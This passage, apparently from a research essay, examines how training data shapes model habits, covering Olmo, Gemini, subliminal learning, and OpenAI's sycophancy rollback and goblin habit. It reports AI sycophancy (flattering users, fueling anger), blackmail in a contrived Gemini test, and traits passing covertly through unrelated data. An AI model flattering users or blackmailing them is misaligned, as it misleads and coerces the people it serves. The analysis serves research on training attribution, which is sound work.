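After three answers, the odds are 16 to 1, so the assistant's probability is about 94%. The model then presents both sides 57% of the time, though it has been trained on no political text. After 20 answers, the probability is so close to 100% that removing five answers would make no measurable difference. Real training doesn't follow Bayes' rule exactly, but the example shows how a habit can come from data that contains no examples of it and can remain after a quarter of that data is removed.

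There is some direct evidence that Olmo had these habits before SFT. The earlier checkpoint often failed to answer questions, which hid how it would have answered them. When Rosser and Lee started its reasoning with "Okay", or counted only its usable answers, its scores on every habit moved closer to the SFT model's. The gap disappeared for some habits but remained for bold text, validating feelings and refusal, the same three that were weaker or absent after training on coding alone.

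They also cut off answers from Ai2's published SFT model just before a habit appeared and had both models continue them. For most habits, the earlier checkpoint continued in much the same way. The exceptions were validating feelings and refusing, which SFT seems to have taught. Filtering reduced refusing but not validating feelings, so a habit that SFT teaches can still be hard to filter out.

Mid-training could have supplied the assistant character. *Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2's report on these models, lists the contents of this stage's 100 billion tokens. About 6% are instructions with answers, including the SFT data from Tülu 3, and about 8% are written-out reasoning. Ai2 included this material partly to prepare the model for post-training.

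Rosser and Lee therefore repeated some tests on the checkpoint from before mid-training. They had to train it four times as long to get a coherent assistant, which then showed mostly the same habits. Filtering worked somewhat better on this model, especially for the habit of validating feelings, and training on coding alone produced less of the assistant behavior. Both results suggest that mid-training made the habits easier to bring out, but it can't be their only source because they also appeared without it.

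In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for this character inside other models. They had three models play 275 roles, such as consultant, ghost and bard, and averaged the activations for each role. The roles differed mainly in how closely they resembled the model's usual assistant. For Gemma 2 27B, they ran the same answers through the version from before post-training and found nearly identical patterns.

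This shows that the earlier Gemma already distinguished an assistant's text from a bard's in much the same way, but not that it would have had the finished assistant's habits. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behavior their account explains.

### Swapping the answers and keeping the prompts

Google DeepMind's interpretability team found a similar problem in its own models. To find which training stage produced the behavior, the team first gave the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only SFT. They scored much like the released versions on a range of safety tests, which suggests that pretraining and SFT together account for most of the tested behavior in these models and that later reinforcement learning adds little.

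In a follow-up, Google DeepMind studied three traits that filtering the SFT data had not removed or might not remove. The first was date confusion, in which Gemini doubts that the year is 2026. The second was blackmail in a highly contrived test. The third was negative emotion after a user repeatedly told the model it was wrong.

The team compared Gemini's SFT with Olmo 3's. An SFT example pairs a prompt with an answer, often written by another model, called the teacher. The researchers took 10,000 prompts from Olmo's data and trained the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on them several times, changing only the answers. One set was Olmo's original answers, written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. The other sets came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1.

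Date confusion and blackmail persisted when Flash trained on Gemini's answers, but not when it trained on Olmo's. Across all the teachers, Flash tended to score higher on a trait when its teacher did. Since the starting model and the prompts were the same, the answers must have caused the differences.

Olmo itself hardly ever blackmails, perhaps because it rarely notices the opportunity. That can't fully explain the result for Flash. After training on Olmo's answers, Flash noticed the opportunity only slightly less often than after training on the others' answers, and when it did notice, it was the least likely to blackmail.

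Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the team switched to Olmo's prompts, and the choice of teacher had little effect. Something about Gemini's original SFT prompts, or its answers to them, probably matters for this trait.

### Dropping a prompt or replacing its answer

The team then looked for small groups of prompts that mattered most. For date confusion, it chose the 734 prompts where either Gemini's or Olmo's answer mentioned a date. For blackmail, it chose the 540 where either answer involved role-play. It ran four versions of each experiment.

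| Answers to the chosen prompts | Answers to all other prompts | Trait after training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Olmo's | Present |
| Olmo's | Gemini's | Absent |
| None (prompts dropped) | Gemini's | Almost as strong as without the change |
| None (prompts dropped) | Olmo's | Almost as weak as without the change |

Replacing Gemini's answers to about 5% or 7% of the prompts removed the trait, but dropping the same prompts did not. A developer who knew exactly which examples showed date confusion could delete all of them and still get a model whose answers expressed doubt about the date.

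Google DeepMind calls these groups of prompts both sufficient and necessary. The first row of the table supports "sufficient" when the other prompts have Olmo's answers. "Necessary" seems wrong in the sense used in the first section, because the trait survived without any of Gemini's answers to those prompts. The second row instead shows that Olmo's answers to them are enough to prevent the trait. Replacing Gemini's answers with Olmo's removes one influence and adds an opposing one, as swapping the labels did in OLMo 2.

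The team suggests that date confusion comes most strongly from prompts about dates but also fits the rest of Gemini's answers. If so, a model trained without those prompts still learns how to treat dates from the other answers, while replacing their answers teaches it something different. The team thinks the blackmail occurs because Gemini's tendency to role-play carries over to the test.

Blackmail also had more possible sources than date confusion. Almost every group of prompts the team tried affected it, including 89 safety-related prompts that one of the models had refused. Using Gemini's answers for those 89, less than 1% of the data, raised the blackmail rate. None of the other groups affected date confusion more than expected from the number of answers swapped.

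### Subliminal learning

A teacher model might also pass on a trait through data unrelated to that trait. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard demonstration. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats and have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard outputs containing anything except numbers and separators, then train a student model on 10,000 of the remaining lists. The student becomes more likely to name cats as its favorite animal.

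If traits could generally pass between models in this way, no filter that looks for visible signs of a trait would work. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation of how it happens. They measured how the instruction to love cats changed the teacher's average activations, and how training on the numbers changed the student's:

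```
v_teacher = average of [original model with trait instruction − original model with neutral instruction]
v_student = average of [student with neutral instruction − original model with neutral instruction]
```

The two vectors pointed in similar directions. When the researchers removed v_teacher from the teacher's activations while it wrote the numbers, the student hardly picked up the trait. Adding v_teacher to a model with no instruction about cats produced numbers that passed on the trait.

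The vector makes the teacher favor cats and slightly changes which numbers it writes. A student with the same original weights can match those numbers by learning a similar vector, which makes it favor cats too. In another model, the same preference affects the numbers differently. When the researchers steered Olmo with its own trait vectors, it got worse at predicting numbers written by a Qwen model with the same traits.

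Subliminal learning is also fragile. In Nief and colleagues' experiments, it was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. In a test of whether a preference for wolves transferred, one student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers, up from 8.9% before training. The rate was only 19.9% when the system prompt called the student ChatGPT instead of Qwen. Blank and colleagues also found subliminal learning only with low-rank training. Cloud and colleagues got strong results through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains its models.

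Rosser and Lee used LoRA, which meets one of these conditions. But QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 generated the answers in Olmo's data, and neither shares Olmo's starting weights. Subliminal learning in this strict sense is therefore unlikely to explain Olmo's habits. Many examples could still each contribute slightly to those habits in ways nobody would notice by reading them.

### Which explanations remain

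Google DeepMind considered several reasons why filtering might fail. Its results count against some of them.

| Explanation | Most relevant result | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining fixed the trait | The same pretrained model lost date confusion and blackmail when trained on other answers | Ruled out for those two traits |
| The prompts leave the behavior open, or encourage it | With the same prompts, the two traits depended on who wrote the answers | Not enough for those two, possible for negative emotion |
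| Subliminal learning | The traits passed from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Flash, which have different starting weights | Unlikely |
| SFT brings out one Gemini persona learned in pretraining | The three traits responded differently to the same changes | Unlikely in its simplest form |
| The remaining answers still imply a persona with the trait | Random mixtures with more of Gemini's answers gave more date confusion | Possible |
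| Mild examples escape the filter | Dropping the obvious examples changed little | Possible |

The last two explanations are hard to separate. Gemini's answers to prompts other than the 734 may contain faint signs of doubt about dates, which the model could learn from directly. Even without those signs, the general style of the answers may lead the model to adopt a persona that would doubt the date. To test this, the team could drop the date prompts, replace any remaining Gemini answer that shows even a slight hint of doubt with Olmo's answer, and retrain. If the model were still confused about the date, that would favor the persona explanation.

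The persona explanation also has to account for differences between traits. If any evidence for the assistant strengthened all of its habits equally, training on coding problems would not have left refusal unchanged. Supporters can reply that refusal is not part of the character the model learned earlier. Tests on the earlier checkpoint make that reply reasonable for Olmo, but without such tests the explanation could fit almost any result.

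### Predicting a change in values from the data

If a trait depends on what most of the data has in common, the average of a dataset might predict it better than any ranking of examples. Another group of researchers tested this with the values that models express. They first gave Olmo 3 7B about 44,000 questions at each stage of training, each setting two values against each other, and used the answers to rank 265 values. The ranking changed most during a round of SFT on ordinary instructions and during DPO, and least during reinforcement learning. SFT moved the ranking toward safety and DPO partly reversed this, which agrees with what Goodfire found in the preference data.

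The researchers then tried to predict such changes without training. For each dataset, they averaged the direction in which its examples should push the model's activations and compared this average with a direction for each value. The predictions were better than chance for most models and datasets but failed for some, including both rounds of Olmo's SFT. The researchers consider the results somewhat inconclusive. Many of the values rise and fall with a model's general tendency to refuse, so a method that detected only changes in refusal could have achieved much of the same success.

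A random 1% of a dataset gave predictions similar to those from the whole, which suggests that whatever the method detects is spread throughout the data. When the researchers ranked preference pairs to find the source of Olmo's new habit of going along with users' delusions, the top pair favored compliance and the bottom pair favored refusal. They point out that every ranking has a top and a bottom, so the top pair alone could not explain why the examples of compliance had outweighed the examples of refusal.

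## Two changes in ChatGPT: flattery and goblins

Ai2 publishes Olmo's checkpoints and training data, so outsiders can test an explanation of its habits by retraining it. OpenAI publishes neither for the models behind ChatGPT, so outsiders have to rely on what the company reports. It has twice explained in some detail why ChatGPT changed. In April 2025, an update made ChatGPT flatter its users. The dates of the change were known, but OpenAI could not say which part of the update was responsible. From late 2025, several models developed a habit of mentioning goblins, which OpenAI traced to a particular reward signal even though the habit had no clear starting date.

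### An update with an exact date

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The company began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. The new version praised users too readily, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this tendency to please the user sycophancy. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from user feedback and its own monitoring that something had gone wrong. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, and the process took about a day.

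The responsible update was clear without a bisection, and rolling it back was much like reverting a suspect commit. But late on Sunday night, hours before the rollback began, OpenAI had also changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. Comparing Friday's answers with Tuesday's would therefore have measured both changes. The new prompt came too late to have caused the flattery, but it makes it harder to tell how much of the improvement came from the rollback. OpenAI doesn't say whether the new prompt stayed in use. It could have separated the two effects by giving both versions of the model the same questions and the same system prompt, but it published no such comparison.

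Restoring the old version may not have eliminated flattery. OpenAI says its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. The update increased an existing tendency, and the question is what caused the increase. Complaints have continued with later models. According to TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*, some users say the flattery is as bad as ever, though the reporter's own five tests suggested otherwise.

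### What the update contained

This update involved new post-training, unlike the faults in Claude's serving software. OpenAI usually tests many small adjustments to training separately, then combines them into one model and evaluates it. In April, the adjustments included ways to make better use of user feedback, memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user) and newer data. For example, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

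OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial on its own but may have contributed to the flattery once they were combined. It believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings sometimes favor agreeable answers, so they probably made the shift larger. OpenAI had also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence of a general effect.

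This is plausible, but OpenAI published no figures to support it, such as how sycophantic the model was with and without each change, or how much weight the main reward signal had before and after. The company also wrote that it was still working to fully understand what had gone wrong.

One change, perhaps the signal from user ratings, may have caused most of the flattery by itself, even though each change had looked beneficial. OpenAI's checks before release included no specific test for sycophancy. The finished update generally did well on the tests OpenAI did run, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Tests that missed the flattery in the finished update could easily have missed it in one of the separate changes too.

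Expert testers came closest to catching the problem when some of them said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) suggest in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* that model diffing could "hypothetically" have flagged the change before release, but they did not have GPT-4o's weights to test this.

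Willison (2025) called OpenAI's first post about the rollback "relatively thin" but welcomed the longer one, comparing it to a good postmortem of an outage. The comparison fits OpenAI's account of the dates and the review process. But Anthropic's postmortem on Claude described a bug that its engineers had reproduced in a short program, and OpenAI's explanation of the flattery includes no comparable demonstration.

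### Sixteen combinations

OpenAI names three changes and says there were others. Suppose there were four in total. Each can be present or absent, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible versions of the model. Training a version with each change alone covers four of them, and the old model and the full update cover two more. That leaves six versions with two changes and four with three. Training all 16 with three seeds each would take 48 runs. With ten changes, there would be 1,024 versions.

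Testing the changes separately can miss a problem that appears only in combination. In this invented example, the main reward signal scores a flattering answer 0.5 points below a candid one, and each change moves the balance 0.2 points toward flattery:

```
flattering score − candid score = −0.5 + 0.2 × (number of changes)
```

| Changes included | Number of versions | Difference in score | Answer that training favors |
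|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −0.5 | Candid |
| 1 | 4 | −0.3 | Candid |
| 2 | 6 | −0.1 | Candid |
| 3 | 4 | +0.1 | Flattering |
| 4 | 1 | +0.3 | Flattering |

Each of the four changes passes when tested alone, but together they fail. Removing any one of them doesn't fix the problem, because the other three are still enough to make training favor flattery. A team that ran both kinds of test would find that no single change was sufficient or necessary, and would have to remove two at once to see the flattery disappear.

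Real changes would differ in strength, and memory or fresher data might affect flattery through something other than the reward. Still, if OpenAI's assessment is right, the real case may have been like this one, with no single change responsible for the flattery.

The strength of a reward signal may also matter less than the example implies. When Bhalla and colleagues penalized general sycophancy during preference training, increasing the penalty only returned the model's sycophancy to roughly its level after SFT, and a very large penalty began to reduce accuracy on other tasks. They think the preference data contained too little information about sycophancy for the penalty to be more effective. OpenAI was using reinforcement learning on different data, so its main signal may have restrained sycophancy more. But a reward can discourage flattery only if some of the answers being compared are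 more flattering than others.

### How the goblins came to light

In March 2026, pants2 complained on the forum Hacker News, in *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, that ChatGPT was using the word "goblins" in almost every conversation. One ChatGPT answer had warned that something "turns into legal goblins fast".

OpenAI had first noticed the habit the previous November, according to its *Where the goblins came from* (2026). Users had complained that GPT-5.1 was too familiar in conversation, and the company checked the model for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked to include them in the check. The results did not seem alarming at the time, but use of the words rose more with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI investigated again.

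The table lists the main findings in the order OpenAI presents them, with the later changes at the end.

| Finding or action | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|
| Use of "goblin" rose 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and "gremlin" 52% | Correlation |
| The "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions | Correlation |
| The reward for that personality favored answers with creature words in 76.2% of audited datasets | Test of a mechanism, using existing answers |
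| During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt | Test of a mechanism, without an intervention |
| GPT-5.5's SFT data contained many examples with creature words | Correlation |
| Mentions in GPT-5.4 fell after OpenAI retired the personality | Intervention on the release |
| GPT-5.5 mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4, although it never had the personality | Correlation |
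| OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered the training data | Intervention in training, with no result published |

The first finding gives only a rough date. OpenAI says the habit may have begun before GPT-5.1. It also reports that use of the word rose by 175%, to 2.75 times its earlier level, but doesn't say how common the word was before.

### From a personality to a reward

ChatGPT let users choose a personality, which added instructions to the system prompt. The instructions for the Nerdy personality called for a playful mentor who would use humor against pretension and enjoy the world's strangeness. Nerdy responses averaged about 78 times as many mentions of goblins as other responses, calculated by dividing each group's share of mentions by its share of responses. OpenAI argues that an internet trend would have spread more evenly. The uneven spread is evidence against a trend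 as the whole explanation, but the model could still have picked up the vocabulary from the web before anything in post-training made it common.

The concentration also doesn't show that training was responsible, because the instructions encouraged whimsical language and people who choose a nerdy chatbot may talk more about fantasy games. OpenAI suspected its training because the habit had grown from one release to the next.

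To test this, OpenAI used its Codex agent to compare answers the model had written during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. The Nerdy reward stood out because it tended to give answers with those words higher scores. This is much better evidence than the concentration, because it identifies something in training that could have led the model to use those words more often.

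OpenAI doesn't say how many datasets it audited or how large the differences in score were. The smallest number of datasets that gives 76.2% is 21, of which 16 would have favored the creature words. If each dataset were equally likely to go either way, the chance of at least 16 of 21 favoring those words would be a little over 1%. OpenAI picked this reward from an unstated number of others, which makes a chance result more likely, but the company already had reason to suspect the personality training.

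A larger problem is that the answers differed in more than one word. An answer with a goblin in it may also have had more jokes and livelier metaphors, and those may have raised its score. OpenAI could have checked this without any training by replacing "goblin" with an ordinary word in the same answers and scoring them again. Even if the word itself didn't affect the score, the reward could still have spread the habit of using it, because training on a playful answer makes every word in it more likely.

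### Why goblins appeared without the Nerdy prompt

The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, so it did not directly explain why goblins appeared in other answers. OpenAI therefore tracked goblin mentions during training with and without those instructions. For example, if mentions rose from 1% to 3% of answers with the instructions and from 0.01% to 0.03% without them, the second rise would be far smaller, but both rates would have tripled. OpenAI saw a similar pattern and concluded that the habit had probably transferred from the Nerdy training.

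This result rules out an effect limited to Nerdy answers, because the rate without the Nerdy prompt should then have stayed flat. But another reward or dataset used in the same run could have raised both rates. The obvious test is to repeat the run without the Nerdy reward and see whether the rate without the prompt still rises, but OpenAI does not report doing this.

OpenAI intervened by retiring the Nerdy personality in mid-March, but the fall in goblin mentions that followed is little evidence about training. If conversations that would have used Nerdy had instead mentioned goblins only as often as all the others, total mentions would have dropped by about two thirds without any change to the weights.

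GPT-5.5 is more informative because it never had the Nerdy personality, so its goblins can't have come from those instructions. OpenAI says that the model began training before the company found the cause, and that its supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins. But OpenAI doesn't say how many examples mentioned them or whether GPT-5.5's reinforcement learning used the Nerdy reward, so either the data or the reward could account for the habit.

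### When a model writes its own training data

OpenAI describes a feedback loop that would connect these findings. The reward favored playful answers, some of which mentioned goblins, so the model mentioned goblins more often. Some of its answers then became SFT data, which strengthened the habit further. Determining what one example contributed is harder in such a loop than it was for the fixed datasets in earlier sections.

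*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) distinguishes two versions of the question of how the final model would differ if training had ignored a particular example. In the first, called replay, all the later data stays the same, while in the second, called intervention, the altered model goes on to produce its own later data. Both versions have the same answer when the training data is fixed in advance.

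As an invented example, suppose that rewarding one answer that mentions a goblin raises a model's rate of such answers from 1% to 2%. In each later round, the model writes 100 answers, and each one that mentions a goblin raises the rate by another percentage point. The rate would then roughly double each round, reaching about 64% after five of these rounds.

| Round | Rate with the first answer | First answer ignored, later answers kept | First answer ignored, later answers written again |
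|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 4% | 3% | 2% |
| 2 | 8% | 7% | 4% |
| 3 | 16% | 15% | 8% |
| 4 | 32% | 31% | 16% |
| 5 | 64% | 63% | 32% |

The first answer appears to have contributed one percentage point if the later answers are kept, but 32 points if the model writes them again. This is because a model with a lower rate writes fewer goblin answers to learn from. MAGIC, which worked well on short stretches of arithmetic training, also holds the later data fixed, so it would measure only one of the 32 points.

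For a tiny change in how much one example counts, Rege proves that

```
full effect = average replay effect + Σ (change in probability of c) × (final result after c)
```

where c stands for each possible course of the later data. Replay leaves out the sum. The two answers can even have opposite signs. In Rege's explanation, a disappointing result early in training may seem harmful when the later data stays fixed, although it is what led the model to try something better in the next round.

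More detailed replays do not solve the problem, because they don't show how the process that generates the data would respond to a different model. Rege proves that a developer could know the replay effect for every possible course of later data and still be unable to work out the full effect.

There is an exception when the model affects later data only through its own choices and the developer knows how likely each choice was. The developer can then reweight the records. For example, an answer that the altered model would have written half as often counts half as much. Reinforcement learning with fixed prompts and a fixed reward may come close to meeting these conditions. They are harder to meet once a company selects some of the answers as SFT data for another model, because the selection may depend on the model in ways nobody recorded.

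Rege also proves that replay becomes accurate when the learning rate is small enough, with the gap shrinking roughly as the square of the rate. The proof covers a simple learner that chooses between two options and requires that neither be extremely unlikely. A word that a model rarely uses may not meet that requirement.

### Tracing a planted behavior to its rollouts

These results are theoretical, but *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tested attribution during real reinforcement learning by planting a habit with a known cause. Nautiyal first trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on ten examples that linked the nonsense word "frobnitz" to another, "QZXBT". Reinforcement learning then ran for 1,000 steps. During the first 200, about half of the model's answers could receive a bonus for containing "QZXBT". A successful attribution method should place the answers that received the bonus near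 the top of its list of likely causes.

The usual methods, which compare gradients, did about as well as a method that used no information about which behavior to look for. About 40% of the answers the usual methods ranked highest had received the bonus, compared with the 9% expected by chance. Nautiyal got about the same result by ranking training steps only by the size of their gradients.

The reason lies in how the training algorithm, GRPO, turns rewards into updates. The model writes a group of answers to each prompt, and the algorithm compares each reward with the rest of its group:

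```
advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation
```

If all four answers in a group receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group does not change the model. If one answer gets a bonus of 8 and the others get 0, the average is 2 and the standard deviation is about 3.5, so the advantages are about 1.7 for the answer with the bonus and −0.6 for each of the others. The bonus therefore created larger updates wherever it appeared. The ranking methods found the steps in which the model learned something, but among those steps they did no better than chance at finding the right answers.

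Scoring answers one by one did not give a stable result. Nautiyal measured how often a method ranked an answer with the planted word above one without it, after correcting for how predictable each answer was to the model. Guessing would give 0.5. The gradient's direction scored 0.49, 0.62 and 0.63 in three runs that differed only in the seed, so a researcher with only one run could have concluded either that the method worked or that it did no better than guessing. When the second model wrote a fresh set of answers, the method's score fell from 0.62 to 0.53.

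OpenAI's audit avoids some of these problems because it compared two kinds of answer rather than ranking individual answers. In the arithmetic study, too, results about kinds of data carried over between runs much better than results about particular passages. But the audit measured which kind of answer the reward scored higher, not what the model learned from those scores.

Nautiyal used a retraining test for that, in an earlier and closely matched version of the experiment. Retraining without the answers that had received the bonus lowered the rate of the planted behavior by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs. Leaving out the same number of other answers had no effect in any run. The test used only 20 questions, so the 15-point reduction was a difference of three answers. Still, neither of OpenAI's accounts includes this kind of evidence.

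Nautiyal deliberately planted a concentrated cause so that attribution would have something to find. Nautiyal notes that Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic agreement transfers with neutral data via contrastive preference optimization*, found sycophancy spread across a whole preference dataset. Filtering it out would have meant removing much of the data. If sycophancy was also spread across the user ratings in the GPT-4o update, a search for the ratings that caused the flattery might find nothing useful.

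### What a retraining test could look like

Removing the whole Nerdy reward would be a crude test, because it would also remove whatever else the model learned from it. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how researchers can remove only the suspected part. In its experiments, a language model judge scores another model's answers, and the judge's preference, for example for one animal over another, can pass to that model through the scores.

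The researchers scored every answer with two judges that had different preferences, and split the first judge's score into two parts:

```
c = (score from judge 1 + score from judge 2) / 2
s = (score from judge 1 − score from judge 2) / 2
reward = c + α × s
```

If the judges give an answer 0.80 and 0.70, then c is 0.75 and s is 0.05. Setting α to 1 gives the first judge's score of 0.80, and setting it to 0 gives the shared score of 0.75. Training with α at 0 stopped the preference from transferring in both settings where the researchers tried it, though the model still learned the required format. The removed part accounted for only a few percent of the variation in the reward, so a small bias in a score can be enough to pass on a trait.

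OpenAI could run a similar test for goblins. It could rescore each answer that mentions a creature after replacing the creature with an ordinary word, use the new score as the reward, and retrain from the same checkpoint with everything else unchanged. If creature mentions then stayed flat both with and without the Nerdy prompt, the extra reward for creature words would be a cause of the rise in both. If mentions still rose, the cause would more likely be the playful style or something else in the run. Each version would need more than one run, since results can vary greatly with the random seed. In the judge experiments, one of the effects disappeared when the researchers reworded the judge's preference.

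The feedback loop needs a separate test, because OpenAI's remedy both removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. Four training runs would separate the effects of these changes: one with both the reward and the unfiltered data, one with only the reward, one with only the unfiltered data, and one with neither. OpenAI has not published results from any of these runs.

Filtering words may not be enough, because a playful answer with its goblins removed may still teach a model the style that produced them. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes training new models on the outputs of models with 14 different quirks. The quirks were visible in about 0.01% to more than 80% of the training samples. When the researchers removed the samples in which a quirk was visible, the newly trained models still confessed to it about as often.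 This evidence is indirect, because confessing to a quirk is not the same as showing it. But it agrees with the results for Olmo's bold text and Gemini's confusion about dates, which also survived the removal of the obvious examples.

### What outsiders could see

OpenAI employees noticed the habit when they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, and the company added an instruction against it there. Willison (2026) quotes the instruction, which told the model never to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. Any later count of goblins in Codex would have reflected the instruction as well as the model's weights. Arena, a service that lets people compare AI models, had no such instruction. A chart of creature words in its GPT traffic, mentioned in *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, independently supported the pattern.

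The same post shows that a test can easily miss the habit. Before OpenAI gave its explanation, the author tested five GPT models for about an hour, collecting ten answers per question. When asked to name a creature beginning with G, GPT-5.2 answered "goblin" five times, while GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time. When asked for a favorite word that starts with "g" and ends with "n", GPT-5.2 answered "goblin" eight times and GPT-5.5 never did. Open questions about fantasy and adventure produced two goblins in 50 answers, both from older models.

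The author took this as evidence against training from human feedback as the cause, and slightly favored the idea that coding personas brought out the goblins. OpenAI's findings suggest otherwise. Its models had been using goblins as metaphors in ordinary conversation, and a request for a single word doesn't call for a metaphor. A bisection based on these questions would have placed the peak at GPT-5.2 and found no goblins in GPT-5.5, even though GPT-5.5 needed an instruction to stop mentioning them.

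*goblin mode 24 hours later* includes an early guess that a few human raters had liked goblin imagery and that training had exaggerated their preference. OpenAI gives a similar explanation but blames the personality reward instead. It doesn't explain why that reward favored creatures. The cause could be the reward's instructions, examples used to design it or the biases of a model that did the scoring. Without knowing the cause, a team writing the next playful reward would not know what to avoid.

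Other critics have asked what OpenAI would have missed if the habit had been less obvious. *the goblins are the paperclips* argues that the company noticed this one only because anyone can search for a single noun. If a reward spread a bias in formatting or in how often a model uses its tools, that bias would be much harder to spot. Bogdanovici, in *how an rl glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture*, makes a similar point about sentence structures and kinds of humor. This criticism seems right, since OpenAI had no test that would have counted flattering answers the way it could count mentions of goblins. OpenAI says its investigation produced new tools for auditing behavior, but it gives no example of using them to find a habit that a search for a single word would miss.

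*the goblins are the paperclips* goes further and calls the episode the cleanest evidence so far that a narrow reward can spread a habit beyond its intended setting. The planted behavior and the experiments with judges provide cleaner evidence, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and observed the result. The post also says OpenAI's remedy was just to ask the model to stop, but OpenAI changed the reward and the data too.

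### Whether later models still do it

Models trained after those changes could provide some of the missing evidence. OpenAI has since released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6, but there seem to be no public figures on how often either mentions goblins. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide for developers, says that GPT-6 Astra may repeat certain phrases across sessions. Its sample instructions for avoiding stock phrases list "delve", "foster" and "leverage", but do not mention goblins or other creatures.

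This is a slight sign that the habit is no longer a common complaint. But the guide lists clichés of AI writing in general, and OpenAI might have left goblins out because ChatGPT's own instructions already suppress them. A better check would be to give GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and the newer models the same few thousand ordinary questions, without any instruction about creatures, and count how often creatures appear in the answers.

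If the newer models are free of goblins, that would be some evidence that OpenAI's remedy works, but it would only partly test OpenAI's explanation. The newer models differ from GPT-5.5 in much more than one reward and a word filter, so their release would again change many things at once.
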